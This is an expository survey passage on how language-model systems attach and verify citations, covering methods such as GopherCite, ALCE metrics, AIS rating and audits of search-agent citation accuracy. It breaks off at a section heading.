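With Google's text-bison model and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the training raised the share of sentences fully supported by their citations from 52.1% with prompting to 67.9%, and to 70.1% with repeated searches. On questions about a company's customer service documents, which were not part of the training, the share rose from 30.2% to 57.2%. These figures may somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers used the same entailment model to build the training data and to score the results.

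A single pass of AGREE also processed fewer tokens than prompting, about 1,210 per question compared with 2,800, because the fine-tuned model no longer needed worked examples. Four passes processed 4,840 tokens per question.

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2-Cite* that models treat a citation marker such as "[3]" as a generic placeholder with only a weak connection to the third document. They replace the marker with a special token whose internal representation is the average of those of all the words in the document. During writing, a small classifier predicts whether a citation should come next and, if so, the system picks the document whose representation fits best. Yu and colleagues report citation scores 5.8% better on average than those of the strongest earlier system they tested. The document's content now directly affects the choice of marker, but that choice still depends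 on how well the document fits the text.

### Before writing: choosing the evidence first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have the model commit to its evidence before it writes. Their method has three steps:

1. The model copies out the spans of text that will contribute to the answer. A span can be a sentence or part of one. The system looks for each span in the documents and drops any that it can't find.
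2. The model sorts the spans into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time, each from its own group of spans.

If Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group of spans and s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences so far, the third step looks for a sentence sᵢ₊₁ that makes

p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

as large as possible. The citation for the sentence is simply Cᵢ₊₁, so nothing has to search for a match afterwards.

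For the wave question, the intermediate text might look like this:

| Step | Intermediate text |
|---|---|
| Spans | (a) "a giant land slide in Lituya Bay, Alaska, caused the highest wave ever recorded"; (b) "a height of 524 metres"; (c) "90 million tonnes of rock and ice" |
| Plan | Sentence 1 uses (a) and (b). Sentence 2 uses (c). |
| Sentence 1 | The highest wave ever recorded, at 524 metres, occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska, after a giant landslide. |
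| Sentence 2 | An earthquake had sent 90 million tonnes of rock and ice into the water. |

The second sentence shows the method's characteristic failure. It mentions an earthquake, but its span does not. The earthquake appears a few words earlier in the source, and the model has that text when it writes because it receives the documents with the chosen spans highlighted. In the human evaluation, raters found 109 sentences that were not fully supported by their spans. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the span or the next one, so a reader who opens the document will usually find them quickly.

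Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method with prompting for citations to whole documents, using Google's Gemini model for both. The version that raters evaluated merges the second and third steps, so the model plans and writes in a single call.

| | Sentences fully supported | Seconds to check an answer or summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: citing during writing | 87.6% | 59 |
| Questions: choosing spans first | 94.4% | 35 |
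| Summaries: citing during writing | 89.3% | 47 |
| Summaries: choosing spans first | 79.9% | 22 |

The clearest benefit is the time saved, since the cited text for the questions averaged 48 tokens per sentence instead of 2,153. The results on support are mixed, partly because a short span is a stricter test than a whole document, which may contain a detail the span lacks. Choosing spans first also left almost no sentences uncited, whereas prompting left more than a quarter uncited for the questions.

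The method is slower than writing in one go and uses more computing power, since the full version calls the model once to select, once to plan and once for every sentence. An early mistake can also affect later steps. If the first step misses the span that answers the question, the later steps have no good evidence to write from.

### Which order gives better-supported answers?

Three of the studies compare writing from passages with writing from memory and then adding sources. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) asked systems to return a short answer and a Wikipedia paragraph that supports it. Five raters judged each pair, on 1,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. In the system that added sources after writing, PaLM answered from memory. The system then searched with both the question and the answer, and returned the top-ranked paragraph that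 contained the answer.

In the table, "supported" means the share of answers or sentences that the cited text fully supports, and "accurate" means agreement with reference answers. Bohnet and colleagues' support figures come from human raters, and the other support figures come from an entailment model.

| Study | Passages first: supported | Passages first: accurate | Memory first: supported | Memory first: accurate |
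|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and colleagues | 65.5% | 41.1% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| Gao, Yen and colleagues, with ChatGPT | 73.6% | 40.4% | 26.7% | 38.3% |
| Ye and colleagues, prompting text-bison | 52.1% | 47.6% | 31.5% | 45.1% |

Support was lower in every case when the model answered from memory. Accuracy fell by less than three points in the two studies from 2023, and in Bohnet and colleagues' study it rose by about eight points, probably because PaLM, which answered from memory, was about 180 times the size of the model that read the passages. Models often answer correctly from memory, but with wording or added details that no available passage matches. In Ye and colleagues' tests, support fell on the customer service questions for both approaches, to 30.2% of sentences with passages and 20.1% from memory.

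However, these comparisons change both whether the model has passages when it writes and when the system chooses the citation. Another experiment by Bohnet and colleagues separates the two. A model read 50 passages and wrote an answer. When the system cited the passage the search had ranked first, raters found that the passage supported the answer 51.0% of the time. When it cited the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer, the figure was 63.3%. The answers were the same in both versions, so the 12-point improvement came entirely from choosing a better passage after the answer was written.

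Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, reach the opposite conclusion to the three earlier studies and recommend adding citations after writing for most high-stakes uses. They tested eight methods, nearly all with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. On average, human raters found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the answers cited after writing, compared with 69% of those cited during writing. The studies disagree partly over what counts as "after", because some of the after-writing methods in this one also retrieve evidence to guide the model, rather than relying on its memory.

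Saxena and colleagues' automatic scores are harder to interpret. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing scores 94% for "correctness" but 27% for "coverage". Correctness combines precision, the share of citations that are right, with recall, the share of the reference citations found. Coverage is defined in almost the same way as recall, but if recall were 27%, correctness could not exceed 43%, even with perfect precision. The two measures must count different things in practice, and the paper does not make clear how they differ. In any case, they score citations by whether they match a reference list, which does not show whether the model used the cited sources.

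### What a citation can record about how the answer was made

A passage that a system finds only after the text is complete cannot meet the causal condition for a faithful citation. The system could find the same passage if a person had written the sentence.

RARR's edits are a partial exception. When RARR changes 1964 to 1958, the snippet causes the change, and a log of the edits would show this. The attribution report does not include that log. RARR selects the report's snippets by their relevance to the questions, and the report has room for only a few, so it can omit the snippet that prompted an edit and include one that changed nothing.

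Retrieving passages first puts them in the context before the model starts writing, but the model may still write from memory, for example when it names the capital of Germany. Citing during writing doesn't show whether a passage was used, because the model writes an inline marker such as "[3]" after the words of the sentence and can choose the passage that fits them best.

Choosing spans first prevents this, because the system fixes the citation before it writes the sentence. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore describe the spans as guiding the whole writing process. Their experiments tested whether the spans support the sentences, but not whether the model relied on the spans to write them. A model that learned the answer in training may select the span about Lituya Bay because it matches that answer, then generate the sentence from its training too, using the span only as a cue.

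A reader cannot tell from the finished answer whether its sources were added after, during or before writing. In 2023, Gao, Yen and colleagues named Bing Chat and Perplexity as products that answered questions with references to web pages, but any of the three orders can produce references at the end of a sentence. The reader would need the product's maker to say whether the model had the passages when it wrote, and whether the system chose each link before or after the sentence it supports.

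## Returning exact quotations instead of links

A quotation puts the relevant sentence next to the claim, so the reader doesn't have to search for it as they would with a link such as LaMDA's. This only helps if the quotation matches the source, and a model that retypes text can introduce errors. A system can prevent these errors by restricting the model's quotations to text that appears in the document, or by having ordinary software copy the words instead.

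Menick, Trebacz and colleagues took the first approach in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Their system, GopherCite, is a fine-tuned version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher that answers a question with a claim and a quotation.

### A claim, a title and a quotation

GopherCite sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search and received several web pages. It then wrote candidate answers, each with text from one page in its context, and returned the one that a second model scored highest.

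Every answer gave the claim in angle brackets, then the document's title in round brackets, then the quotation in square brackets, with percent signs between these parts. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence that lists the cartoon's characters, including "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". Software can easily split such a string and display the parts separately.

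The pattern also fixes the order of writing. If c is the retrieved text,

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

The model writes its claim first and then chooses a quotation for it. The document is in the context throughout and may well have shaped the claim, but the choice of quotation could not have, because it came afterwards. Menick and colleagues state that they do not try to guarantee that the quotation reflects the model's reason for the claim. An exact quotation therefore shows that the text is real, but not that it supports the claim or that the model used it.

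### The constraint, token by token

While GopherCite writes the claim, it can use any token. When it opens the round brackets, software restricts it to the exact title of a document in its context. Inside the square brackets it can only continue the current extract as the document does, start another extract, or close the quotation. The software enforces this by removing all other tokens before the model selects one. If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability is

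p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summing over every u in A

for tokens in A, and zero for the rest.

Suppose the retrieved document is "The wave struck Lituya Bay in 1958. The wave was 524 metres high." The model has already claimed from memory that the wave struck in 1964, and it must now quote the document. To keep the example short, we treat each word as one token and ignore the option of starting another extract.

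| Quotation so far | Permitted next | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | any word in the document | The |
| The | "wave", or close | wave |
| The wave | "struck", "was", or close | struck |
| The wave struck | "Lituya", or close | Lituya |
| The wave struck Lituya | "Bay", or close | Bay |
| The wave struck Lituya Bay | "in", or close | in |
| The wave struck Lituya Bay in | "1958", or close | 1958 |

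In the last row, the model might give "1964" a probability of 70%, "1958" 20%, the closing bracket 5% and everything else 5%. Only "1958" and the closing bracket are permitted. Together they had 25%, so after rescaling "1958" has 80% and the closing bracket 20%. The model will usually copy the true date, but one time in five it will stop at "The wave struck Lituya Bay in", an exact quotation that is useless because it leaves out the date.

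The claim still gives the year as 1964, because the constraint does not apply to claims. The user therefore sees an answer that contradicts the quotation. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written a false quotation that matched its false claim, and the error would have been much harder to catch.

A quotation can consist of several pieces because the model may start another extract partway through. The worked examples in GopherCite's prompts join the pieces with an ellipsis. Each piece is exact, but leaving out the words between them could change the meaning.

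After its first round of fine-tuning, GopherCite quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without any constraint, so the constraint addressed a common fault. But its implementation was a prototype, and in later training the researchers also had to penalise malformed and inexact quotations, even with the constraint on.

### Training on what raters preferred

A model that can only quote real text can still quote an irrelevant sentence. To teach GopherCite to choose well, Menick and colleagues paid raters to compare pairs of answers. Raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then said which answer they preferred.

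The researchers first gave Gopher a few worked examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 that raters had judged both plausible and supported. Like WebGPT's developers, they then trained a reward model, using 7 billion weights and 33,242 comparisons. Some comparisons came from a fact-checking dataset and paired an answer that had a genuine supporting quotation with the same answer accompanied by random sentences.

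The researchers used the reward model to rank GopherCite's candidate answers and to train GopherCite further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version of GopherCite.

The reward model receives only the claim and the quotation, because that is what a user sees. If the next sentence in the source document withdraws the quoted statement, the reward model can't detect it.

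### Results with and without declining

The main tests used 115 factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 requests for explanations from ELI5, a collection taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Version | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
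| With reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 answers | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| With reinforcement learning, best of several answers | 74.8 (of 64) | 66.9 (of 16) |
| Reference answers and evidence from people | 83.5 | not tested |

Generating many answers and keeping the best one improved GopherCite more than reinforcement learning did. The margins of error are about six to eight points, so the two highest GopherCite scores on factual questions are not clearly different. The explanation questions were easier to support than most, because the researchers kept only those whose top Reddit answer contained a link. Raters still preferred these Reddit answers slightly more often than GopherCite's.

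GopherCite can also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if the best candidate's reward score falls below a chosen threshold. When it attempted only 70% of questions, just over 90% of its factual answers and 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. The next table converts the rounded figures to outcomes per 100 questions.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
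| Factual, attempting all | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Factual, attempting 70% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, attempting all | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanations, attempting 70% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

Letting the model decline removes about two thirds of the bad factual answers, but roughly 17 of the 30 questions it refuses would have received a good answer. That trade is sensible for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz. The 90% is higher than the 83.5% for human reference answers, but the comparison is uneven because the human score covers every question.

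### Genuine quotations, false answers

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page reporting the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are genuine, and raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

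Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When they compared the answers with the benchmark's reference answers, they judged only 22.4% truthful, against 31.0% for the original Gopher, which gave no quotations. The gap is partly due to the benchmark counting "I don't know" as truthful, since GopherCite almost always gave a direct answer in this test. The two models had nearly the same share of answers that were both truthful and informative, 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher.

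The raters were too generous, because a page that reports a slogan does not support the claim that a drink makes people grow wings. Their comments suggest that they knew the answers weren't literally true. Stricter rating would help, but Menick and colleagues identify a deeper problem: a model that has to quote cannot support the true answer if no page on the web states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because articles debunk the myth that they use only 10%.

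Some true claims are not stated in any sentence that a system could quote. To support the claim that no US president was an AI researcher, for example, a system would need the occupations of every president. A quotation can also come from an unreliable page or from a study that other researchers failed to replicate. Quoting more accurately would not solve these problems.

### Letting software do the copying

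Anthropic offers the second kind of guarantee to developers who build on its Claude models. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, software first divides each document into sentences. The model then writes its answer with citations in an internal format, and software converts each citation into a location and the text found there, so the model doesn't need to retype the sentence. The programmer Willison connects the feature to an earlier pattern that Matt Yeung named Deterministic Quoting, which took complex code to build.

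The documentation's example uses a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." In the response, the words "the grass is green" come with the cited sentence, the document's title and number, and the character positions where the sentence starts and ends. For a PDF, the response gives page numbers instead of character positions. A developer can use this information to show the quotation beside the claim.

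A May 2026 version of the page states that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic adds in a tutorial that the feature will not cite documents or locations that the developer did not provide. This rules out invented sources but does not ensure that the cited sentence supports the claim, even though the documentation introduces the feature as returning the passages that support the model's claims.

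Some claims may also lack a citation. Anthropic advises developers who extract data fields from a document to check that each field has both a value and a citation, because the interface guarantees neither. Instructions to return only structured data may leave a response with few citations or none. Developers can also supply a title and background notes, which the model receives but cannot cite, so the citations cannot show the true source of a claim that comes from them.

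For PDFs, the guarantee applies to the text that software extracts from the file. A scan without extractable text can't be cited at all.

Google promises less for Gemini's links, which may only be related to the response. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested Gemini's "Double-check response" feature in August and September 2024 and found that the cited sources fully supported only 15.0% of the sentences that needed a citation.

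### How long should the cited passage be?

A single sentence is quick to read, but it may not make sense alone. If one sentence names a person and the next says whose son "he" was, neither alone supports a claim about his father. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested how the length of the citable unit affects citation quality.

They divided long documents into blocks of k sentences, with k ranging from 1 to 32, and asked four open models to answer questions and cite blocks by number. The models always had the complete document, so only the divisions changed. Larger blocks naturally bring in more text, so the researchers compared only claims that cited a similar total number of sentences. If a claim cites n blocks, that total is

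V = n × k

They scored citations by F1, which combines precision, the share of cited blocks containing something relevant, with recall, which measures whether all the cited text together supports the claim. Another language model made these judgements and agreed with human annotators on F1 for 81% of 200 sampled statements.

For all four models and every range of V tested, the best block was longer than the shortest available. In 12 of the 16 combinations, it was four or eight sentences. When Llama-70B, one of the larger models, cited 8 to 15 sentences for a claim, F1 rose from 0.372 with single sentences to 0.667 with blocks of eight. Answer accuracy hardly changed. The best length also depended on the task. For Llama-70B, blocks of four worked best for questions that combine separate facts, and blocks of sixteen worked best for summaries of government reports.

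Some of this improvement comes from the scoring. Suppose a claim cites eight consecutive sentences that together fully support it, but only three of them are relevant. Scored as eight separate citations, they have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of about 0.55, but scored as one block, both scores are 1, even though the reader receives the same text.

Wang and colleagues reply that this effect doesn't change recall, because recall pools all the cited text, and that recall fell at the longest block length in 14 of the 16 combinations. This shows that very long blocks do harm, but not that single sentences do. A more relevant result is that, for the two largest models, recall peaked at blocks of eight when a claim cited 16 to 31 sentences. Moderately long blocks probably do help, but less than the F1 scores suggest.

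The study did not measure how long people took to check the citations. From annotating, the researchers had the impression that they often needed to read beyond a citation of one or two sentences, while the main effort with blocks of sixteen or more sentences was finding the relevant part. Slobodkin and colleagues found that short spans saved readers time compared with whole documents, but this doesn't show that a sentence is quicker to check than a paragraph. Anthropic's feature allows either length, since the model can cite several consecutive sentences together and developers can define longer blocks.

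### How far to paraphrase

A system that has found good quotations must still decide how much to rewrite them. Worledge and colleagues define five kinds of answer, from a list of extracts to free writing:

| Kind of answer | Relation to the sources |
|---|---|
| Extractive | Consists only of extracts from the sources |
| Quoted | Joins exact quotations with a few connecting words |
| Paraphrased | Gives the same information in different words |
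| Entailed | Can omit or combine information, but adds none |
| Abstractive | Can add claims that have no source |

The researchers used GPT-4 to write quoted answers to questions drawn from a pool of 480, then had it rewrite those answers in the three freer styles. This kept the underlying sources the same. Crowdworkers rated how useful each answer seemed. The researchers also timed them as they judged whether each sentence's citations supported everything in it.

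Quoted answers were the quickest to check. The reader only has to make sure that a quotation isn't out of context, whereas a paraphrase also has to be compared with the original. Paraphrasing alone increased checking time by more than 40%. The slowest answers to check were those that GPT-4 wrote without retrieved sources and a separate tool added citations to afterwards. They took about three times as long as quoted answers, and only 43.4% of their sentences were fully supported.

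Answers less tied to the source's wording seemed more useful. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four facts about the films and their directors. The entailed answer began with "No" and named an Argentine and a British director. The crowdworkers' times don't include the work of inferring the "No" from the quoted facts, so they overstate how much effort a quoted answer saves someone who needs that conclusion.

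Worledge and colleagues report a gain of over 200% in perceived usefulness from one end of the range to the other. This figure is hard to interpret because ratings ran from 1 to 3, and an average on that scale can't rise by more than 200%. The ratings also don't measure accuracy, since the crowdworkers may not have known whether an answer was true.

The researchers recommend extracts or quotations for high-stakes work such as finding legal documents. An entailed answer suits questions that require combining several facts or simplifying them for a child, because a string of quotations leaves most of that work to the reader.

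### Quoting from memory

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote without retrieving anything. Their method, Quote-Tuning, relies on models having memorized some of their training text word for word. It rewards a model for reproducing passages from Wikipedia, and a fast lookup tool then identifies which parts of an answer appear there.

The reward is an existing measure called the QUIP-Score. For an answer x and a collection of documents C,

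QUIP(x) = (25-character sequences in x that appear in C) / (all 25-character sequences in x)

The sequences overlap, so a sentence of 100 characters contains 76 of them. To create training data without needing human ratings, the researchers had a model write several answers to each of 20,000 questions. They paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, then trained the model to prefer the high-scoring one.

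Quote-Tuning raised the average score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, from 34.9% to 54.5% on Natural Questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers from the original model achieved 50.4% but required much more computation. The tuned model's scores on general ability tests fell by less than two points.

In one example, the question was which basketball player has won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award most often. The original model answered LeBron James. The tuned model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and quoted Wikipedia's statement that he had won it "a record six times". On TruthfulQA, the model's combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. GopherCite showed no clear gain on the same benchmark, perhaps partly because it quoted from the whole web, which includes novels and slogans as well as encyclopedias, although the two studies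 also used different models and judges.

An answer can have a high QUIP-Score and still be false. Changing one digit in the middle of a copied 100-character sentence breaks at most 25 of its 76 25-character sequences. The altered sentence would still score about 67%, well above the tuned model's average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not distinguish a few long quotations from many short ones. Since 25 characters is about five words, a model could score well by joining stock phrases around a false name.

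The answer also comes without a source passage. The lookup tool can highlight the words that appear in Wikipedia, but a separate search is needed to find the article and show the surrounding text. Even a long match doesn't establish where the model learned the words, because other websites copy Wikipedia and the model may have trained on those copies too.

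## Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim

Even when software guarantees that a quotation is exact, as in GopherCite, a person or another program still has to compare it with the claim. A thorough check of an answer has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite any claim that depends on the surrounding text, so that it makes sense alone.
3. Decide which claims need a source.
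4. Open the cited source.
5. Judge whether the source supports the claim.

Most researchers treat each sentence as one claim, because software can easily find where sentences end. But a sentence may contain several facts, and one unsupported fact is usually enough to fail the whole sentence. In the third step, Gao, Yen and colleagues assume that every sentence needs a citation, because almost all the sentences models wrote in their tests contained real information. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, instead ask a language model whether each sentence needs a source, and discard those that don't.

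Opening the source is hard to automate because pages disappear, sit behind paywalls or block automated visitors. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this problem by using the page text that the system saved during its search, but this requires access to the system's logs.

### The AIS test

Much of the research uses the definition of support from the AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) framework. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a statement s as attributable to a source P if a typical reader would agree that "According to P, s".

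A statement has to make sense on its own before anyone can apply the test. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "He was 25 years old". No source can support this sentence, because "he" could be anyone. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is still incomplete, since it was true for only one year of his life. The claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues call this kind of standalone paraphrase an explicature.

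The source for the claim about Harrison's age when the album was released is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the release, November 1968. A reader can work out his age from these dates, so the passage supports the claim. A harder example is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, which add up to 558, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to make no assumptions beyond the text, and careful people may disagree about whether such general knowledge is an assumption.

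The raters work in two stages:

1. The rater receives the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether all the information is interpretable.
2. If it is, the rater receives the source and decides whether it fully supports all the information.

Raters first see the output without its source, so that they judge strictly whether it can be understood on its own. Someone who has just read about Harrison's age will easily understand the reply "it was 25", but a user without the source may not. In the second stage, an output fails if it is misleadingly worded, omits important context or changes even a small detail. Five trained raters judge each output, and the majority decides. Raters can also set an example aside, for instance because its source requires expert knowledge, so AIS scores are less informative about specialised subjects.

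Researchers combine the results of the two stages into a score in different ways. Rashkin and colleagues report the share of interpretable outputs that the source supports. For one small model, raters found 43.0% of outputs interpretable and 82.6% of those supported by the source. Bohnet and colleagues report the share of all answers that pass both stages, which would give the same model a score of about 36%.

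A yes-or-no verdict also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes a finer scale called AttrScore, which has separate labels for claims that the source contradicts and claims that go further than the source. The difference matters because a contradicted claim is probably wrong, whereas a claim that goes too far may be true and need only a better source.

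### Citation recall and citation precision

AIS doesn't penalise an answer for citing too much, so a model could attach every retrieved passage to every sentence and leave the reader to find the useful one. ALCE, a benchmark by Gao, Yen and colleagues, therefore has two measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences.

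Let C be the set of passages that a sentence s cites, and let φ(text, s) be 1 if the text supports s and 0 if it does not. Then:

- The recall of s is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(all of C together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, the passage does not support the sentence alone, and the others support it without its help.
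- The precision of c is 1 if the recall of s is 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose that a search has returned these five passages:

- A: The highest wave ever recorded struck Lituya Bay, Alaska, in 1958.
- B: Strong currents make the entrance to Lituya Bay dangerous for boats.
- C: The 1958 wave in Lituya Bay reached 524 metres.
- D: The Empire State Building is 443 metres tall, including its antenna.
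- E: A landslide caused the 1958 wave in Lituya Bay.

A model uses them to write a three-sentence answer with one superfluous citation and one missing one.

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest wave ever recorded struck Lituya Bay, Alaska, in 1958. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| The 1958 wave in Lituya Bay was taller than the Empire State Building. | C, D | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
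| A landslide caused the 1958 wave in Lituya Bay. | nothing | 0 | none |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/4, or 75%. Passage B is irrelevant because it does not support the first sentence, which passage A supports on its own. Neither C nor D alone supports the comparison with the Empire State Building, but both count toward precision because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported. The sentence about the landslide is true and passage E supports it, but it doesn't count toward recall because the model didn't cite E.

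The rule for irrelevant citations can penalize a citation that partly supports a claim. Suppose passage B said only that a large wave struck Lituya Bay in 1958. A human rater would accept B as partial support for the first sentence and score precision at 100%. ALCE would still score it at 75%, because passage A fully supports the sentence on its own. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their automatic precision scores lower than human raters' scores.

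A system could score almost perfectly on ALCE's citation measures by returning a retrieved passage as its answer, as it could on RARR's attribution score, so ALCE scores fluency and accuracy separately.

### Replacing the raters with software

Human checking is slow and expensive, so most studies calculate φ automatically. ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion weights, trained on pairs of texts labeled for whether one follows from the other. Given the cited passages and the sentence, the model returns 1 if the sentence follows from the passages and 0 if it doesn't. Bohnet and colleagues use an entailment model in the same way and call the method AutoAIS.

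Gao, Yen and colleagues found that TRUE's judgements matched those of human raters 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

Mistakes on single sentences can partly cancel out in an average. Raters gave ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions a recall of 74.7%, and TRUE gave them 75.3%. This can't be relied on, however. Suppose that a judge gets 85% of its verdicts right, both when the source supports the claim and when it doesn't. If the true rate of support is p, the judge will on average report

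0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.7p

A system with a true rate of 50% would score 50%, but one with a true rate of 90% would score only 78%. Errors of this kind pull scores toward 50%, so the gap between good and bad systems looks smaller than it is.

The scores become less reliable if a system uses the judge to choose its answers. In one of Gao, Yen and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the system kept the one with the highest automatic recall. The automatic score rose by 8.6 points, to 83.9%, but the human score rose by only 4.6, to 79.3%. Choosing answers by the judge's score favours better answers, but also answers that the judge scores too highly.

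More recent studies tend to use a general language model as the judge, with a prompt that states the criteria. Such a judge can explain its verdict or choose among several kinds of error. Hirsch and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5 mini, on 50 sentences from research reports. Two graduate students independently gave each sentence one of six labels, such as "hallucination" or "insufficient citations", and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the final human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa between the two students was 0.71, so much of the remaining disagreement may come from sentences that are hard for anyone to classify.

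Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, summarise other evidence on how reliable language models are as judges. On AttributionBench, a 2024 test of automatic support checking, even a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task scored only about 80%. A 2025 comparison of fact-checking models on 14 benchmarks found that ambiguous human labels substantially changed which models ranked highest. Language models acting as judges can also favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or their own writing.

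A judge that makes no mistakes would still pass a claim that the model wrote from memory, provided the cited passage agreed with it.

### Working links, unsupported claims

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports an early audit in which people rated the citations of AI search engines such as NeevaAI and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they accompanied (citation precision).

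Current systems search far more widely. Onweller and colleagues, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, audited 14 models in May 2026. They gave each model a web search tool and used 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. Each model wrote a report with links, and software extracted every pair of a sentence and a cited page. If a citation came at the end of several sentences, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no citation. It then fetched each page and scored each pair on three tests:

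- Link Works: can the software open the page?
- Relevant Content: is the page on the same topic as the sentence? A language model judges this from the page's first 5,000 characters.
- Fact Check: does the page support the facts in the sentence? A language model judges this too, and a fact that is absent or uncertain fails.

The table gives the results for eight of the models, as percentages.

| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
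|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

The links in these reports nearly always lead to a page on the right subject, but for most of the models, the page fails to support the sentence about half the time. A reader who only glances at the sources would therefore trust the reports too much. Newer models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored over 20 points lower than Opus 4.5 on Fact Check. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations.

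Onweller and colleagues then varied the limit on how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. Fact Check scores fell as the limit rose.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. They say a model that has collected many pages is more likely to confuse them or combine their facts wrongly.

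The scoring method may also explain part of the fall. The judge compares each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail against both. Models that search more have more chances to write such sentences. The shallowest searches may have produced few citations, which would make the starting figures uncertain. The fall is large enough, particularly for GPT-5.4, that extra searching clearly didn't help by this measure, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

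The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often it agreed with people.

### Links to pages that never existed

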